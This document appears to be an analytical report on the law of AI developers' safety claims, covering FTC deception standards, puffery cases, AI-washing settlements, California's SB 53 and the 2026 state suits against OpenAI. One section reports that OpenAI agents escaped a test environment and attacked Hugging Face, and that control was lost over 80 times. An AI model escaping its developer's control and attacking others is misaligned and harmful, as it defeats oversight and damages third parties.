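In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing, and the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain. Both companies were expected to sell shares to the public, and American elections were approaching. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to look like the safest investment and to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Rules that require expensive audits could hold back those competitors, since a company with billions in revenue can afford audits more easily than a new one.

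Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the warnings drew attention away from harms that already exist, such as military uses of AI that kill people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had the same worry about defining safety only in terms of catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who does fear catastrophe, complained instead that the talk was using up political will that could have produced real restrictions. Critics with different views on the risk of catastrophe therefore all think the companies benefit from discussing it on their own terms.

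Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. If so, the upcoming share sale can't explain why the company started, although it might explain why its warnings grew louder. OpenAI's spokesperson said that people want to know AI is being developed safely, which "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and mentioned the training pause.

Anthropic's lobbying supports its reply better than OpenAI's does. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic has generally engaged positively on safety laws. It reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. It also reports that OpenAI changed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month and had a connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. A company that calls for regulation in a speech and opposes a specific law may have good objections to that law, but the speech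 is then poor evidence of what the company wants.

A warning can be both profitable and true. A locksmith who advertises after a series of burglaries wants to sell locks, but the burglaries still happened. Incidents and tests are better evidence of whether AI is dangerous than the motives of the people warning about it. Those motives matter more for judging the claim that the companies issuing the warnings are the right ones to trust with the danger.

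### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some claims about a company's conduct using the public record, but they need internal documents or insiders' accounts to check others. Misleading benchmark reports are the easiest to check because other researchers can usually repeat the test.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they would need access to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a safety framework | The text, and how it differs from earlier versions | Whether managers follow it when a deadline is close |
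| It gives safety a share of its computing power | Whether the promise states an amount and a date | How many chips each team received |
| It has a large safety staff | Names, titles and published research | What people do all day, and whether anyone acts on their findings |
| Outside experts tested the model | Who they were and what they published | What they left out, and whether the company changed the model afterward |
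| It paused training | Whether new models appear | Which work stopped, for how long and why |

Companies could move many of these claims into the middle column by writing them differently. OpenAI could have promised to spend at least 5 percent a year of the computing power it had secured by July 5, 2023 on superalignment, and to have an outside auditor publish the percentage, measured in chip-hours, on July 5 of each year from 2024 to 2027. It could also have promised to let employees speak to the auditor without risking their shares. Publishing the percentage without the total would have revealed few commercial secrets. The first report would have exposed a shortfall on July 5, 2024, without anyone having to talk to a reporter.

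## Safety claims before regulators and courts

Regulators and courts can sometimes make a company hand over records that an outside auditor would want to see. So far, though, most legal records about AI developers' safety claims give only one side's case. A complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove, and a settlement ends a dispute on agreed terms, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. Only a judge or jury can establish that a statement was deceptive, and by early December 2026 no American court appears to have done so for a leading developer's safety claims.

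### When a claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A company deceives consumers if its statement or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Many state consumer laws use a similar test, and Florida's requires judges to give great weight to the federal one.

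The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so its test resembles the broader definition of safetywashing. The FTC presumes that claims about health or safety are material. It judges a claim aimed at a particular group, such as teenagers, by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. The word "safe" is ambiguous, so a developer that called its model "safe" after testing only whether it would help with weapons could be liable for what parents reasonably took the word to mean.

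A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, according to another FTC policy statement, from 1984. A developer that advertises a low error rate before running the tests has broken this rule, even if the results are good.

Defendants usually argue that the statement was puffery, a boast too vague or exaggerated for reasonable people to treat as fact. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors argued that a health insurer had misled them by praising its integrity and its efforts to obey the law. A federal appeals court rejected the case and called one of the statements a textbook example of puffery.

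The surrounding advertisement can turn a boast into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), another appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. The slogan became misleading when it appeared with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough, because customers could take those comparisons as the basis for "better". Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

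### Three sentences about safety

If a developer writes "we care about safety" on its website, a court would probably call the statement puffery, since it describes an attitude. Proof that the developer had cut its safety budget might not change that, because a company can care about safety while caring more about something else.

Whether "Our model is the safest" is a boast or a factual claim depends on where it appears. It is probably a boast if it stands alone on a billboard, but beside a chart comparing the model's refusals with those of three rivals, it becomes a claim that the tests support the word "safest". The developer would then need evidence about the harms its customers have in mind. Even if its model did refuse most often, a customer who took "safest" to cover other harms could have been misled.

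"Our model fabricates fewer than 1 in 1,000 statements" is a factual claim, and anyone with enough of the model's output can test it. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no fabrications in n independent statements would be

(1 − 0.001)<sup>n</sup>

If a model fabricates 1 in 1,000 statements, the probability of finding no fabrications in a random sample falls below 5% when the sample reaches 2,995 statements. A developer that checked 500 statements and found no fabrications would therefore not have a reasonable basis for claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000, since a model that fabricates 6 in 1,000 would pass the same test about 5% of the time. The developer would also have to say what counts as a statement and where the questions came from. A model might meet the standard on questions about capital cities and fail badly on questions about case law.

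### Companies that settled

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers over AI washing. From 2019 to 2023, Delphia had claimed that it chose investments by applying machine learning to data its clients shared. According to the SEC's order, Delphia told examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data in this way and had built no algorithm to do so, but it kept making such claims. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert forecasts driven by AI. The SEC said both claims were false.

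Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Both accepted a censure and an order not to repeat the violations. The firms agreed to the orders without admitting or denying what the SEC calls its findings, and no judge tested those findings at a trial. The SEC relied on rules that require only negligence, so it did not have to show that either firm intended to deceive. The cases were fairly simple because they concerned whether a technology existed, which is usually easier to establish than whether a real technology is safe.

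The Texas attorney general's settlement with Pieces Technologies in September 2024 concerned something closer to a safety claim. Pieces sold hospitals a program that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for the staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the program's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

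By the calculation above, a company that found no severe hallucinations would have to check about 300,000 summaries to support a rate that low. Even then, the rate would depend on what the company counted as "severe". The settlement deals with both problems. For five years, if Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to check the product's performance. It must also warn customers about harmful uses that it knows of or could reasonably discover.

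The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned a similar gap between advertised and tested accuracy. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general text had found an accuracy of 53 percent, barely better than chance. Workado settled, and the order forbids it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

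### Statutes on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. This rule could cover the survey answers in which some companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had implemented their frameworks.

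SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A false claim that a chatbot is good for lonely teenagers would therefore fall outside the law, no matter how many of them the chatbot harmed.

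The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that reported an honest but mistaken test result would probably be protected, while one that sincerely made a claim it had no good reason to believe would not. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report them.

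New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general could sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

SB 53 does not appear to have led to any public enforcement action by early December 2026, but at least one developer has been accused of violating it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy, and that its wording was ambiguous. A developer can almost always claim to have followed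 its framework if the wording is ambiguous enough.

### The FTC inquiry

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official said the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

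In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the agency wanted marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use these to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew at the time.

An inquiry is weak evidence that anyone broke the law. The day after the FTC confirmed its investigation, Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The FTC's powers over a first offense are also limited. ABC News says the agency's investigations can lead to civil penalties. For a first breach of the general ban on deception, however, the FTC usually gets an order against repeating the conduct, and penalties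 follow only if the company disobeys it.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", to which the state responds "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the suit has ten counts and asks for up to $10,000 per violation.

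The table applies the deception test to some statements that the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. The classifications are estimates, since no court has ruled on them.

| Statement | Probable treatment | What a court would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Puffery | Whether specific false claims appeared beside it |
| ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" | Disputed | Whether parents took it as a promise about the result |
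| ChatGPT helps keep teenagers "safe by default" | Factual claim | Which protections were on, and how often they failed |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Probably puffery | Whether users relied on it for medical or legal advice |
| ChatGPT's agent surpasses people at realistic data science tasks | Factual claim | How OpenAI ran the tests |

Florida also faults OpenAI for advertisements that show ChatGPT running a farm or managing someone's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can respond that ChatGPT itself displays a notice to check important information. Under FTC policy, fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, so this defense may depend on what users noticed.

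Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than its language suggests. Florida cites a study in which several companies' chatbots made errors on about 45 percent of questions, all of them about news. The study supports the argument that OpenAI should have warned people, but it doesn't measure ChatGPT's error rate on the tasks in the advertisements.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately in their own courts but share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about a product that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say that OpenAI hid the danger behind a façade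 of safety that included its nonprofit status, its app's age rating and its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research.

The accusation about computing power describes something close to what researchers call safetywashing, but it may be one of the hardest to win under consumer law. The states would have to show that OpenAI's promise misled consumers and was likely to affect their decisions. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child may never have heard of the promise. The states could much more easily connect that choice to a claim that the app suits thirteen-year-olds.

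The states suing OpenAI want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this restriction would have to decide what "aligned" means and what evidence would prove it, and researchers have not agreed on either.

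OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The company had answered Florida by calling its protections for minors "industry leading". This safety claim is vague, but a court can examine the specific features the company listed, such as a tool that predicts a user's age.

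Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* that Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on November 17 accusing OpenAI of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety. Counting California, at least twelve states had sued by the end of November.

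### California and the escaped agents

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over how it tests its models. The suit follows a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state suit over the cyberattacks, although Bernard and Hendrix had found a count about the testing of autonomous agents in Iowa's complaint a month earlier.

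The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

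Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may be a reason to sue them too, but it doesn't bear on whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

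OpenAI could argue that a later breach does not make its earlier statements false. That argument would be much weaker if the company already knew its safeguards did not work when it made them. The case may therefore depend on what OpenAI's staff knew at the time, which internal messages and monitoring records could show.

The caption of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law has no exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it covers claims unrelated to catastrophe. Its penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, far below the $1 million in SB 53, but a state can try to count every misled customer as a violation. These would be sensible reasons to prefer it, though the attorney general may have had others.

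No court appears to have ruled in these suits on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), but that ruling decided only which court should hear the case. On December 4, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, still described the eight states' claims as allegations.

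### What the law can reach

Consumer law is most effective against specific statements made to people deciding whether to buy or use a product. Securities law works the same way for statements made to investors, so a company preparing to sell shares faces more legal risk if it gives a false account of its safety program. Promises to the general public are harder to enforce because a regulator has to identify someone whose decision they were likely to affect.

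Neither law does much to restrict calling a research project "safety." In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that compared its product unfavorably with a competitor's. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim, reasoning that when scientists accurately describe their data and methods, their conclusions on a disputed question are closer to opinion than to fact. A paper that reports a better score on a reading test and calls it progress in supervising AI would probably have the same protection. To rule against it, a judge would have to decide what counts as safety research, and most people who want good research would rather leave that to researchers.

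The protection ends if researchers invent data. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used falsified research results to get federal grants. An applicant who describes a project honestly but exaggerates its importance for AI safety does not run this risk. Foundations that don't want to fund capability work presented as safety work therefore have to check applications themselves or write conditions into their grants.

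### Accurate claims or vague ones

A company can reduce its legal risk by making its claims more accurate or more vague, and vague claims take less work. A developer whose lawyers object to "fabricates fewer than 1 in 1,000 statements" could test its system properly, or it could write "built for accuracy", which nobody can disprove. In the signaling model, penalties deter false claims, but developers cannot choose claims too vague to be false.

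Something like this may have happened with environmental claims. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, nearly a quarter of the companies with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicize them. People call this "greenhushing" and often attribute it to fear of being accused of greenwashing, though the companies may have had other reasons.

SB 53 could push safety frameworks in the same direction. It requires large developers to publish a framework and penalizes them for not following it, so a firm promise is now riskier than a promise to consider something. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a weaker one less than two months after the law took effect. The timing is poor evidence that the law caused the change, since Anthropic also had competitors to think about and was probably discussing the change before the law took effect.

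Lawsuits can also discourage developers from being candid about risk. Florida asked in September for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval, and its motion quotes the company's own warnings. These include a board member's statement that there is a meaningful risk of losing control of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. Using such statements is fair, because they help show what the company knew when it called its product safe. But another developer's lawyers might conclude that its executives should stop talking about danger. OpenAI had not stopped by mid-September, when it published a policy of disclosing incidents even if their significance was uncertain.

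The settlement with Pieces is a better model than a penalty alone. The company can keep advertising a number if it explains the number or has an auditor check it, which makes the claim easier to test. Pieces can still avoid this condition by advertising no numbers. Hospitals can prevent that by refusing to buy from a company that won't state an error rate, and a legislature could require every seller to publish one.
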